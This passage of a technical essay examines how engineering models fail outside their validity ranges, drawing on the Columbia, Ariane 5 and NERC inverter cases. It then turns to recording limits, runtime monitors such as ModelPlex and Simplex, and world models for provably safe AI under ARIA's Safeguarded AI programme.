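Such a margin can disappear when the equation is applied to a much heavier piece of debris. According to the engineers' briefing, a 3-cubic-inch piece needs a speed of about 200 feet per second to penetrate the coating, and this threshold varies with volume and mass. Debris that travels at 750 feet per second and strikes at an angle of 20 degrees has a perpendicular speed of 257 feet per second, 57 above the threshold. If a much heavier piece needed only 100 feet per second, the excess would be 157. Depth grows with the two-thirds power of the excess, so it would almost double. An equation that overestimated the depth by 50 percent for small pieces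 would therefore underestimate it for the heavier piece if the user kept the 200-feet-per-second threshold.

### The wing's leading edge

The foam did its fatal damage to another part of the wing, the leading edge, according to the Board's findings, which Spaceflight Now reproduced. The leading edge is made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite that withstands more heat than the tiles.

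For these panels the engineers used an equation similar to Crater. Its 1984 calibration was based on ice cylinders 0.875 inches thick and 3.75 inches long. The equation predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees. Of the 15 possible impacts the team considered, one had the foam hitting the leading edge, at 21 degrees.

The engineers again explained away an alarming prediction. They judged that foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees because it is less dense than ice. But a solid ice cylinder of the tested size weighs about 34 grams, while 1,200 cubic inches of the foam weigh about 760 grams, or 22 times as much. The engineers allowed for the foam's lower density but had no data from which to allow for its greater mass.

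### What happened to the warning

The engineers reported the gap in size to the mission's engineering managers. Their slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", but its last lines stated that the flight condition was significantly outside the test database, with a volume of 1,920 cubic inches compared with 3 in the tests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cites Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, who proposed "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better headline.

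An hour after that briefing, a manager summarised it for the team in charge of the mission. He mentioned uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. According to the transcript, he called Crater the official evaluation tool and did not mention its range.

The Board concluded that the team had used Crater well outside its test database and that the analyst had too little experience with it. He had run the program only twice before and had reservations about using it for this piece of foam, but he did not consult the more experienced group in California that had previously done or supervised such analyses. The Board also judged NASA's tools, including Crater, inadequate for evaluating debris damage.

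Much of the Board's criticism, however, concerns management. Managers had shared their belief that the strike was harmless before any analysis started. Three requests for images of the wing produced none, and engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. A better equation might have made no difference under those conditions. The Board considered a rescue by another shuttle conceivable if managers had established the damage before the seventh day of the flight, so a photograph of the wing might have changed the outcome.

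When a model gives an alarming result outside its valid range, the user cannot trust the number, but also cannot conclude that the true value is less alarming. The user has to get the information some other way.

NASA later issued a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, first in 2008 and then as revision B in 2024. Under it, anyone who presents simulation results for an important decision must state whether the model ran outside its limits or violated its assumptions. They must also rate the credibility of the results on several factors, including validation, the quality of the input data and the model's history of use.

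Such a rule would have moved the volumes from the bottom of the slide to where managers expected to find them, but it could not have made up for the lack of tests with large pieces of foam. It also works only if somebody has recorded the right limits. An engineer who checked the foam only against the limits on Crater's variables would have reported a single violation, by a factor of three.

### Ariane 5 and a number that grew too large

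The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) is the official investigation report. The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), describes a normal flight for 36 seconds, until both inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's position and motion, failed at the same time. Without these measurements, the rocket could no longer steer.

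In this case engineers had reused software rather than a physical model, but the software was safe only under an assumption about a physical quantity. A module from the older Ariane 4 calculated the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. The largest number that fits is 32,767.

The programmers had looked for conversions that might overflow in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. Their analysis showed that the horizontal bias could not become too large, which was true for Ariane 4's trajectory. On Ariane 5's trajectory, however, horizontal velocity built up about five times as fast.

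When the value no longer fitted, the conversion failed and the computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and failed for the same reason. The rocket didn't need the value at that point, because the module's purpose was to align the system before lift-off. The module kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement for Ariane 4, where restarting the alignment after an interrupted countdown could take hours.

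### Would a contract have prevented it?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call the failure a "reuse specification error". They point out that the 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. Their remedy is a contract, here a condition that the program states and can check before it runs the module:

$$\text{horizontal bias} \le \text{maximum bias}$$

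"Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane" argues that an explicit contract stating the reused module's validity condition would probably have prevented the Ariane 5 crash. Tools could have checked the condition during testing. More importantly, reviewers would have compared every use of the module with its contract and seen that Ariane 5 did not comply. The paper concedes that the programmers would probably have switched the check off in flight to save computing time.

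Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replies that the proposed condition is wrong. It takes an integer as input, but the program failed while converting a floating-point number (one that can have decimals) to an integer, so it would have failed before reaching the check. The condition also sets no lower limit, so it would accept a large negative number that does not fit into 16 bits.

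These mistakes are easy to correct, and they don't undermine the general case for contracts. But they show that even someone who knows how the accident happened can write a condition incorrectly. The Ariane programmers would have had to write it years before the accident, for an event they considered improbable.

Garlington's objection about the trajectory is harder to answer. To compare the contract's condition with the new use, a reviewer would have needed the range of the horizontal bias on Ariane 5, which depends on the flight profile. The companies had deliberately left that profile out of the specification for the inertial reference system because they assumed that it did not differ much between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5. Even with a perfect contract, the supplier's reviewers would have had nothing to compare it with. Tests with the contract switched on would also have passed, because the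 supplier did not test with the new trajectory.

However, an explicit limit might have prompted someone to ask for the profile. Unlike a bare conversion, a stated "maximum bias" gives a reviewer a reason to find out how large the bias will be. The evidence does not settle whether a reviewer would have asked. Jézéquel later replied that the article was much less ambitious than Garlington had taken it to be.

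Garlington has the better evidence for his own remedy. The Inquiry Board found that a test of the whole system could have exposed the fault without any change to the code. Its recommendations include more complete testing, external reviews, better documentation and better communication between the companies. The fault would have appeared in any test that fed the real computer the planned trajectory, although Jézéquel and Meyer are right to object that, in general, testing cannot cover everything and the only fully realistic test is a launch.

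The case also shows that a check on a running system needs a safe response as well as a correct limit. The failed conversion in effect acted as an assertion, because the computer detected a value it could not convert and stopped. Stopping is usually the right response in a simulation, but in flight it destroyed the rocket. If the program had capped the value at 32,767, the error would have been harmless, since nothing used the value after lift-off.

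### Grid models that missed real disturbances

Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, software-controlled devices that convert their output to alternating current. Grid planners simulate how these plants will react to a fault, such as a short circuit on a transmission line. If many plants cut their output at once, the grid loses power when the fault has already disturbed it.

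The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid and investigates large disturbances. NERC (2025) analysed ten disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly reduced their output. The reductions totalled nearly 15,000 megawatts, about 10,000 of which occurred between 2020 and 2024. The average reduction of about 1,500 megawatts is more than most nuclear reactors produce.

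An alert the following month, NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), puts the total at more than 15,000 megawatts. It states that planning studies had not predicted these events and that NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues Public Report* (2023) had already found that modelling and studies were deficient for solar, wind and battery plants, and that the performance of large solar plants posed the greatest risk.

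Some of these errors come from using a model for the wrong kind of study. Planners can represent a plant with a generic model from a standard library or a model specific to the manufacturer's equipment. The generic models describe the grid's voltage by its magnitude and angle, without following the waveform. This works well when the magnitude and angle change slowly compared with one cycle, which lasts 16.7 milliseconds at 60 hertz.

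An inverter can react within a small fraction of a cycle. Suppose its protection shuts it down when the voltage exceeds 130 percent of normal for one millisecond. Such a spike lasts only 6 percent of a cycle and hardly changes the voltage magnitude that the generic model uses, so the simulated plant keeps running when the real one would disconnect. No choice of parameters can correct this, because the model has no variable for the spike. Engineers need a more detailed model that calculates the voltage waveform from moment to moment.

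NERC therefore considers generic library models sufficient for the basic model of a whole interconnection, one of the few very large grids that cover the continent. It recommends equipment-specific models for detailed reliability studies, such as the one before a new plant connects. Its guidance asks plant owners for both kinds of model, but only a small percentage supplied them.

### Right model, wrong numbers

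Other errors occur well within a model's range because someone entered the wrong parameters. NERC collected data for 150 plants and compared the settings that owners reported from the field with the values in the owners' own model files and in the files that planners use for the whole interconnection. The table gives the share of comparisons that matched.

| Setting | Field and owner's model file | Field and interconnection-wide model |
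|---|---|---|
| Response to frequency switched on or off | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response when frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response when frequency is low | 41% | 46% |
| Drop in frequency before the plant responds | 42% | 35% |

The strength of the response determines how much a plant changes its output when the grid's frequency departs from 60 hertz. With a typical setting, a 100-megawatt plant lowers its output by 3.3 megawatts when the frequency rises 0.1 hertz beyond the small deviation that the plant ignores. If the model uses half the real response strength, it predicts a reduction of only 1.7 megawatts. The error is minor for one plant, but it adds up to 167 megawatts for 100 such plants.

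A mismatch in the table shows that two records disagree, and either may be wrong, so the table does not establish that 70 percent of the models are deficient. Owners also typed their model's values into a worksheet, and the entries for the three numerical settings matched the owners' own model files in only 54 to 69 percent of cases. Some of the mismatches must therefore be clerical. Even so, a planner who cannot tell which of two values is installed in the plant does not have a reliable model of it.

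Correct values in a model can also become wrong later. NERC warns that updating an inverter's software can reset its controls to the factory defaults. The model then still describes the plant as it was before the update, and inspecting the model alone won't show the error.

Part of the power loss came from protection settings rather than from models. About two thirds of the settings that owners reported did not use the inverters' full capability, which limits how well the plants can stay connected through a disturbance. An accurate model would have predicted such a shutdown, but someone would still have had to change the setting to prevent it. NERC names poor models and poor study practices as contributing causes of the ten disturbances, but it does not break down the total megawatts lost by cause.

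By May 2025, NERC had issued ten reports on major events and four lower-level alerts, but it found that plant owners were not implementing its voluntary recommendations. Many owners could not supply basic data about their own plants without help from the manufacturer. NERC concluded that the requirements for connecting new plants were insufficient.

Its May 2025 alert asks owners to obtain reports that compare each model with measurements on the real product, and to verify that the installed settings match those used in the studies. It asks planners to compare existing plants with their models. Owners and planners had to respond by August 2025, but the alert sets no penalty for not carrying out the actions.

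### How often does this happen?

In these cases, reuse failed even though the limit was on record. Boeing's engineers had the sizes of Crater's test pieces. The limit on the horizontal bias was in a document, and the companies knew Ariane 5's trajectory. The inverters' settings were in the plants. In the Ariane and grid cases, the people who relied on the limit or the model did not have the facts about the new conditions that they needed to check it. In the Columbia case, the engineers had both the limit and the new conditions, but found reasons to dismiss the difference between them.

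These cases do not show how often reuse outside the intended range leads to failure, since they were recorded only because something visibly went wrong. Suppose engineers in one industry use models outside their ranges 100 times a year, engineers in another do so 10,000 times, and each industry has one accident that year. The two accident reports could look the same, although the risk per use differs by a factor of 100.

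Smaller errors are less likely to be recorded. Van Mierlo and colleagues found the mismatch in their high-pass filter because they were studying validity and measured the finished circuit. A company with the same mismatch might adjust the circuit on the bench and never publish anything. If a building's heating uses 10 percent more energy than the simulation predicted, people may not examine the pipe model.

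A record of successful uses can mislead in the opposite direction. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA knew of four flights on which foam had broken off the same part of the tank, and all four shuttles had landed safely. Managers took this history as evidence that foam was not a danger to the flight. But even if one in seven such losses destroyed the shuttle, the chance of four safe landings in a row would be

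$$\left(\frac{6}{7}\right)^4 \approx 54\ \text{percent}$$

The same arithmetic applies to a component model that has worked outside its range a few times.

Of these cases, NERC's comparison of settings comes closest to providing a rate, because it covers plants whether or not they had failed in a disturbance. The results still depend on which owners responded. NERC received so few submissions by the first deadline that it extended it by two months, and owners with orderly records may have found it easier to reply. The comparison also measures disagreement between records, which is a different problem from using a model outside its range.

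To estimate how often engineers use library components outside their ranges, researchers would have to take a random sample of simulations, including those with no reported problems, and compare the conditions in each with the range of every component it uses. They would first have to measure any range that no one has established.

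## Recording limits with a model and monitoring them in operation

Engineers can reduce the risk of failures like those of Ariane 5 and the grid models by attaching more information to the model itself, so that the next user receives both. They can also compare the model with the real system during operation, which can reveal violations nobody foresaw.

### The origin of a number

*Towards Modelica Models with Credibility Information* (Otter, Reiner and colleagues, 2022) introduced Credibility, a free Modelica library from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The library replaces a parameter's bare number with a record that holds its value, origin, uncertainty and calibration.

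The author labels the origin as unknown, estimated, provided (by a data sheet or supplier), computed, measured or calibrated, the six options in OpenModelica's *Traceability information*. The author can add a short explanation and a reference to a document, preferably one in a version control system, where nobody can change it by accident. If the author enters nothing, the uncertainty defaults to "unknown", according to OpenModelica's *Basic uncertainty definitions*.

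The resistance and its uncertainty in the following record come from OpenModelica's *Uncertainty information*. The other entries are illustrative.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 200 ohms |
| Source | Provided |
| Explanation | Nominal value from the supplier's data sheet |
| Reference | Data sheet, revision 3, in the project archive |
| Uncertainty | Truncated normal distribution, ±10 ohms, 2 standard deviations |
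| Calibration | Empty, because the value comes from a data sheet |

The resistance lies between 190 and 210 ohms, with a standard deviation of 5 ohms before truncation. An ordinary normal distribution has no limits and would allow a tiny chance of a negative resistance, so the library truncates it at both ends. An engineer who knows the limits but not the probabilities can enter a plain interval instead.

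For a table of measurements, the library stores a lower and an upper curve. A single number $\lambda$ moves the whole table between them, from −1 for the lower curve to 1 for the upper. Suppose the gearbox efficiencies of 0.86 and 0.94 from the earlier example are each uncertain by 0.02. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, they become 0.87 and 0.95. Shifting the whole table keeps the curve smooth, but it cannot represent a table that is too high at one end and too low at the other. It also does not limit extrapolation, so at 130 newton-metres the shifted table gives an efficiency of 105 percent.

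These records document parameter values but not the range over which the model is valid. A record for the 250-ohm resistor that Van Mierlo and colleagues measured could have every field filled in and still omit the 48.1-volt limit above which the simple formula fails.

Engineers often use such uncertainties in Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a run many times with randomly drawn parameters. In the simulated comparison of resistor models, the simple model gave a current of about 0.39 amperes and the model with self-heating about 0.365. If the resistance is uncertain by 5 percent, the simple model gives currents between 0.371 and 0.411 amperes. The current from the self-heating model lies outside this band, even though the band appears to cover the engineer's uncertainty.

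Calibration can hide the same error. OpenModelica's *Calibration information* recommends holding well-known parameters constant, such as the length of a robot's arm, and fitting poorly known ones, such as friction, to measurements. If an engineer fits the simple model's resistance to the self-heated current, the fitted value is about 7 percent too high. The model then matches the calibration data but is wrong at low voltage, where the resistor stays cool.

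In their 2021 paper, Gall and colleagues asked for a Modelica language element that states a model's domain of validity, so that the limits would not exist only in the documentation. The Credibility library addresses the other gap they named, the lack of parameter tolerances and distributions. The library is still at version 0.3.0, according to DLR's *Credibility Library*. Otter, Reiner and Tobolar acknowledge in *Credibility* that users have to copy some of the data by hand into the tools for calibration and Monte Carlo simulation.

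### Records of a whole simulation

Other work in the Modelica community documents how and why people produced a simulation. System Structure and Parameterization (SSP) is a standard format for exchanging models made of several connected parts. The Modelica Association's *SSP Layered Standard Traceability* (2025) extends it with files that link a design decision to the simulation behind it, and the simulation to its requirements, models, parameters and test results. Each file is a snapshot, so the tools have to keep the history.

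A further file describes an individual model. It can use MIC Core, a set of common entries that includes the model's purpose and validation procedure. Heinkel, Vandamme and colleagues (2025) present MIC Core in *Traceability and Support of Simulation & Modeling using SSP-Traceability Layered Standard* as a way to tell whether a model is usable for an application. Their overview lists "valid parameters", the entry closest to a validity range, among the entries that still differ between standards. They expected several commercial tools, including Dymola and IPG CarMaker, to support a basic set of these records by the end of 2026.

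In *Towards Continuous Simulation Credibility Assessment*, Ahmann, Le and colleagues propose grading such records automatically whenever someone changes them. The customer chooses one of three credibility levels based on the consequences of a wrong decision, the probability of a failure and the simulation's influence on the decision. Each level includes the checks of the levels below it. A requirement must be clear and verifiable at the lowest level, link to its source and its test results at the next, and use a standard file format at the highest.

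A false assumption can pass all three checks. The requirement "the model shall assume still air" is clear, and an engineer can link it to a test and store it in the right format, even if the physical system operates in wind. The continuous assessment tracks changes to the files, not changes in the physical system. The Modelica Association similarly says that its own standard cannot guarantee the quality of the process that the files document.

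### What survives export

Suppliers often don't want to hand over their equations, so they export the model under the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI). This standard packs a compiled program and a description file into one unit, called an FMU, that many simulation tools can run. Ahmann and colleagues warn that the recipient loses access to the modelling assumptions as well as the source. How much information about the model's limits remains in the FMU depends on the kind of limit and the exporting tool.

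| In the Modelica model | Where it can go in the FMU | How it can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| `min` and `max` | The description file, next to each variable | The exporting tool leaves out internal variables, or the importing tool ignores the values |
| Assertions | The compiled program | The exporting tool omits the check; if it keeps it, the user still cannot read the condition |
| Documentation | An optional folder | The supplier leaves the folder out |
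| Credibility records | Parameters of the unit | The author never filled them in |

In FMI 2.0, `min` and `max` describe the region for which the unit was designed, and the standard leaves their use to the importing tool. It has no corresponding entry for assertions, so a recipient learns of an asserted limit only when a simulation violates it. When a compiled assertion fails, the unit can return a status code, such as a warning or an error, and pass a message to the importing tool. If the unit contains its own solver, the importing tool also receives only the outcome of whole steps. It can retry a failed step with a shorter one only if the unit can restore its earlier state, which is an optional feature.

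A recipient can test whether an exported model still enforces a limit by setting an input beyond it. If a pipe filled with SimpleLiquidWater returns results at 500 K without a message, the medium's temperature assertion was lost in the export. This test works only for limits the recipient already knows.

Export preserves the Credibility records better because they consist of ordinary parameters. Otter and colleagues give an example in which the exported unit contains the source and uncertainty of its values. But an FMU has no standard place for a statement such as "accurate to 0.001 amperes up to 48.1 volts at 50 °C", so a supplier has to put it in the documentation or an added file, which users may not read.

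### Checking inputs and checking outputs

Once the real system is running, a monitor can compare measurements with the model's limits or predictions. The simplest monitor measures the inputs and surroundings and raises an alarm when one of them leaves the validity range. For the 250-ohm resistor, it would measure the supply voltage and the ambient temperature. Another design feeds the measured inputs into the model and compares the predicted current with the measured one.

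| What goes wrong | Check on the inputs | Comparison of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The supply rises to 60 volts | Alarm at once | Alarm when the resistor has warmed up enough |
| The resistor ages and its resistance changes | No alarm | Alarm, if the change exceeds the tolerance |
| A neighbouring part heats the resistor | No alarm, unless a sensor is close enough | Alarm, if the change exceeds the tolerance |
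| Two resistors in series heat up equally, and the only output sensor is between them | No alarm | No alarm |

Input checks can detect a problem before the model's error grows, so they are the better choice when a brief error could cause damage. However, they cover only the influences that someone listed as assumptions and installed a sensor to measure, and they can't detect a change in the part itself.

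Comparing a model's outputs with measurements can reveal an error without a list of possible causes, but only if the error affects a measured quantity. In the last row, the measured voltage matches the prediction although the current does not. Agreement is also weak evidence that the model will hold under conditions that have not occurred yet. For example, a pump model can match every measurement through a mild winter and fail at the first frost.

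Engineers need to check both that a model's inputs are in range and that its output is correct, because neither check replaces the other. Doing both also helps narrow down the cause of a wrong output. If all the inputs are in range, then the range is missing a condition, the part has changed, or a sensor is faulty.

### A crane and its digital twin

Mertens and Denil tested comparing outputs on a laboratory crane, about 50 by 70 centimetres, that carries a 5-centimetre container from one side to the other. Its digital twin is a model of this particular crane, which they update with data from the crane. For every trip, the twin calculates a path, the crane follows it, and software compares the measured position, speed and swing angle with the simulated ones.

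They used five measures of disagreement from conventional model validation and set the threshold for each at its highest value in ten normal trips. They then wanted to imitate worn bearings, which would lower the cart's top speed. Tightening the cart's screws was hard to undo precisely, so they left the crane unchanged and instead raised the top speed in the model by 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent, with ten trips at each setting. The table gives the smallest of these faults that each measure detected.

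| Measure | Position | Speed | Swing angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Average relative error | 2% | 5% | Not reliable |
| Mean distance in standard deviations | 10% | 10% | About 20% |
| Total distance in standard deviations | Not reliable | Not reliable | Not reliable |
| Largest relative error | Not reliable | Large faults only | Large faults only |

An earlier simulation study suggested that all five measures would work. It used a different fault, a rope up to 10 percent too long or too short, and had no measurement noise, so we can't tell which difference mattered more. Mertens and Denil suspect a third cause. Raising the top speed in the model also changes the path it calculates, and the crane may follow the new path with a different normal error. Because the experiment changed a number in the model, it shows that the method detects that kind of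 error, but the method's response to real wear remains untested.

The thresholds can also cause false alarms in normal trips. If normal trips differ only by chance, the next one is as likely as any of the first ten to have the highest value of the eleven. A measure therefore raises a false alarm in 1 of 11 normal trips on average, or about 9 percent, and the twin monitors up to 15 combinations of measure and quantity. Reducing the rate for one measure to 1 percent would require a threshold equal to the highest value in 99 normal trips. Mertens and Denil discuss this trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms but give no rate.

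After an alarm, their software adjusts the model's top speed until the simulation fits the measurements again. The crane reached 0.282 metres per second on average. When the adjustment started from the model's faulty value, the average estimate was 0.294, which is 4 percent too high (they report 2.4 percent). Starting from 90 percent of the faulty value gave 0.279, but choosing that starting point requires already knowing that the crane is slower than the model. They concede that one could simply read the top speed from the measurements.

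Such a repair makes sense if nothing but a parameter has changed. If the cause is something the model leaves out, the software may still find a top speed that improves the fit. Mertens and Denil give the example of a gust of wind, which their method could detect as an anomaly but not identify. They describe the crane model as valid in an indoor laboratory but not in a harbour. Refitting a model also means rechecking any validity range or safety margin calculated with the old value.

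The comparison starts only after the crane has finished its trip and stored the data, so it can help schedule maintenance but cannot stop a swinging container from hitting someone during the trip.

### Switching to a model that fits

A monitor can also choose which model to use. *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (Biglari and Denil, 2023) describes a simulated car that has to decide whether to overtake two slower ones. It can predict the other cars' positions by assuming constant acceleration or, with less computation, constant speed. The constant-speed formula omits the term $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, so its error after three seconds is 9 metres for a car braking at 2 metres per second squared, but only 0.9 metres for one braking at 0.2.

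Both formulas assume that the other cars stay in their lanes. A third model also simulates their lane changes, but it takes much more computation. The turn signal of the car in the middle is the influencing factor that determines which model the program uses. When the signal isn't blinking, the formulas are valid, and the overtaking car changes lanes. When it is blinking, the program switches to the third model, and the overtaking car stays in its lane.

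This arrangement fails when a driver changes lanes without signalling, because the program keeps using a model that excludes the manoeuvre. Biglari and Denil mention traffic, road and weather conditions as further factors to add. They built no procedure for finding such factors and assumed the models had already been validated.

To choose quickly, the program follows a decision tree, a short series of questions, instead of searching the whole library. The designers prepare the tree by hand from the models' validity frames. The paper argues that this saves computing time, which is plausible, but doesn't measure the saving. For the last choice, between the two simple formulas, the published procedure runs both and uses the faster one if their decisions agree, which takes longer than always running the better one. The paper also refers to a map, prepared in advance, of the situations in which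 the faster formula is good enough, and only something like that map can save time on the road.

### ModelPlex: deriving the check from the proof

The crane's thresholds came from ten trips, and no argument connects them to safety. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer supply such an argument in *ModelPlex* (2014). Their method starts with a model of a controller and its physical surroundings for which a theorem prover has confirmed a safety property. From this model, it derives a condition that is true only if the model could have produced the observed change.

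They illustrate the method with a water tank. Let $x$ be the water level, $m$ the height of the rim and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two decisions. In each cycle the controller chooses a rate $f$ at which the level should change, and the model assumes that it changes at exactly this rate. The tank cannot overflow if the controller obeys $f \le (m - x)/\varepsilon$. With $x^+$ for the level after a time $t$, the main parts of the derived condition are

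$$f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f\,t, \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon, \qquad x^+ \ge 0$$

Suppose the rim is at 2 metres, the level is 1.90 metres and the controller sets the fill rate every 10 seconds. It may then raise the level by at most 0.01 metres per second. If it sets the rate to 0.005 metres per second, the level should be 1.95 metres after 10 seconds. If the sensor reads 1.97 metres, the second equation is false and the monitor raises an alarm. The cause could be a leaking valve or heavy rain, and the monitor detects the mismatch even if nobody listed these causes in advance. If every step passes the check, each observed level is one that the verified model could have reached, so the proof applies to the real tank at those moments.

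Real sensor readings never satisfy an equation exactly, so the model has to include a disturbance. If the rate can differ from $f$ by up to 0.001 metres per second, the monitor accepts any level from 1.94 to 1.96 metres. The controller must then allow for the disturbance by choosing a rate of at most 0.009 metres per second instead of 0.01, and the theorem prover has to verify the revised model. A larger allowance reduces false alarms but makes the controller more cautious.

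The monitor compares only the levels at the start and end of each cycle, so water could spill over the rim and settle in between without being detected. Neither the proof nor the check covers properties that the model has no variable for, such as contamination. The guarantee also excludes the step that triggers the alarm. If a burst pipe adds 20 centimetres in 10 seconds, the first reading that fails the check is 2.15 metres, and the tank has already overflowed.

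Mitsch and Platzer therefore add two further checks. One tests the controller's decision before the valve moves and can replace a bad decision with a safe one, so the controller can be complicated and unverified. The other calculates whether the tank would stay safe until the next decision if its surroundings departed from the model by a stated amount. If a burst pipe causes a larger departure, the tank can still become unsafe before the next decision.

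### Deriving the assumptions to monitor

Sanjit Seshia's *Introspective Environment Modeling* (2019) addresses the earlier step of finding the assumptions. An algorithm starts from the system and the guarantee it must meet, then searches for assumptions about the surroundings that are sufficient for the guarantee and that the system's own sensors can check. This avoids having to describe everything that could happen around the system. In the version for planning programs, the algorithm looks for a way the surroundings could prevent the system from meeting its guarantee, adds an assumption that rules this out, and repeats until it finds no more.

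The two heated modules from the section on connected components show the idea by hand. With $h$ for the degrees of warming from a module's own heat and $k$ for the fraction it picks up from its neighbour, the pair stays below $h/(1-k)$. The heat model's 40-degree limit then gives the assumption to monitor:

$$\frac{h}{1-k} < 40$$

If $k$ is 0.25, $h$ has to stay below 30, and if $h$ is 24, $k$ has to stay below 0.4. Dust and blocked vents matter only through their effect on $h$ and $k$, so the condition can omit them and is much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong in the housing. However, no sensor measures $k$ directly, so the engineer would have to restate the condition in terms of power and temperature to meet Seshia's requirement that the system can check its assumptions.

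The search can only use quantities in the description of the system and its surroundings. If that description omits heat from a nearby engine, the derived assumption won't exclude that heat. Seshia presents the method as an idea with worked examples and solves a simplified version of the problem, so it is still unclear whether the method is useful for a large physical model.

### After the alarm

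An alarm helps only if the system can respond safely. The fallback must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. Ariane 5's backup computer did, and so does a car that falls back on braking when the violated assumption is that the road is dry. At 25 metres per second, the car stops in 52 metres if it decelerates at 6 metres per second squared, but it needs 313 metres on ice, where it decelerates at 1 metre per second squared.

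Control engineers often pair two controllers in an arrangement that Lui Sha called Simplex. A capable but complicated controller normally runs the system, and a simple, well-understood one takes over before the system leaves the region where the simple one can keep it safe. For the two modules, the fallback can be a relay that cuts the power. It works whatever the state of the vents, as long as the relay opens and the surroundings stay cool.

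The engineer then has to set the alarm early enough. Suppose each module produces at most 10 watts and has a heat capacity of 300 joules per kelvin. Even if no heat escapes at all, the warmer module heats up by no more than

$$\frac{10}{300} \approx 0.033\ \text{kelvins per second}$$

or 2 degrees per minute. If the sensor reports every 30 seconds and the relay needs another 15 to respond, the temperature can rise by 1.5 degrees before the power is off. Suppose heat stored inside the module adds another 1.5 degrees afterwards. The alarm then has to go off at 37 degrees above the surroundings, not 40. As the verified maximum in normal operation is 32 degrees, this leaves 5 degrees for sensor errors without constant false alarms.

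The calculation uses the power and the heat capacity but not the cooling, because the alarm is meant for cases where the cooling model is wrong. If the engineer had taken the rate of warming from the simulation, in which the vents are clear, the relay might have opened too late.

Some systems have no safe way to stop. A rocket 37 seconds into its flight cannot pause for an engineer to intervene, and an aircraft has to keep flying on whatever model its fallback uses. The designers of such systems need a second controller that tolerates larger errors, and they have to show that it can take over from every state in which the alarm might sound. Handing control to a person takes longer. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 200 metres in the 8 seconds a driver might need to look up and understand the situation, so a monitor that compares predictions only a few seconds ahead would hand over control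 too late for the driver to correct it.

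## Composed world models and proofs about AI systems

Some AI safety researchers want a mathematical proof, before an AI system starts running, that its actions will keep its surroundings within stated limits. Such a proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the actions affect the surroundings. A natural way to build a world model of a power grid or a chemical plant is to connect component models.

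### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three parts. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. The AI system can remain a black box.

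The guarantee holds in the real world only to the extent that the world model does. The definition therefore requires the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to be conservative.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by the safety they would provide. At level 1, the model is a trained black-box simulator. At level 3, human experts have fully audited its causes and effects. At level 4, the model is formally verified to be a sound abstraction of fundamental physics, meaning it allows for everything that can really happen. The paper places hand-built models at level 4 or 5, but that is too high for the Modelica Standard Library. Its SimpleLiquidWater model is not a sound abstraction of water in an open vessel, because it has no state in which the water boils away.

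The paper acknowledges that a designer's assumptions may hold only part of the time, so the world model has to represent where its components apply and the uncertainty about them. For models derived from physics, the specification should also require the system to stay within the domain where the theory is accurate.

A footnote gives a simple calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

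$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A controller that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 in a year. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the formula guarantees a probability of only 59 percent. Guaranteeing 99.9 percent would require $\varepsilon$ below about two in a billion. The real probability may be higher, since many model errors are harmless. But somebody has to supply $\varepsilon$, and an estimate based on the model's known weaknesses leaves out the assumptions that nobody noticed.

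### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially directed. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

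The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, which made a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for the programme much less valuable. ARIA ended the selection process for that team shortly before applications closed. It also broadened the programme's toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to other uses, including software and hardware verification. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids.

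In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, restated the plan in *Safeguarded AI*, moving the £18 million once meant for machine learning to the toolkit and making cybersecurity the first application. She considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient. Possible applications still include physical systems such as power electronics, water treatment and grid planning, and the programme's theorists are still working on a common language for combining different kinds of models.

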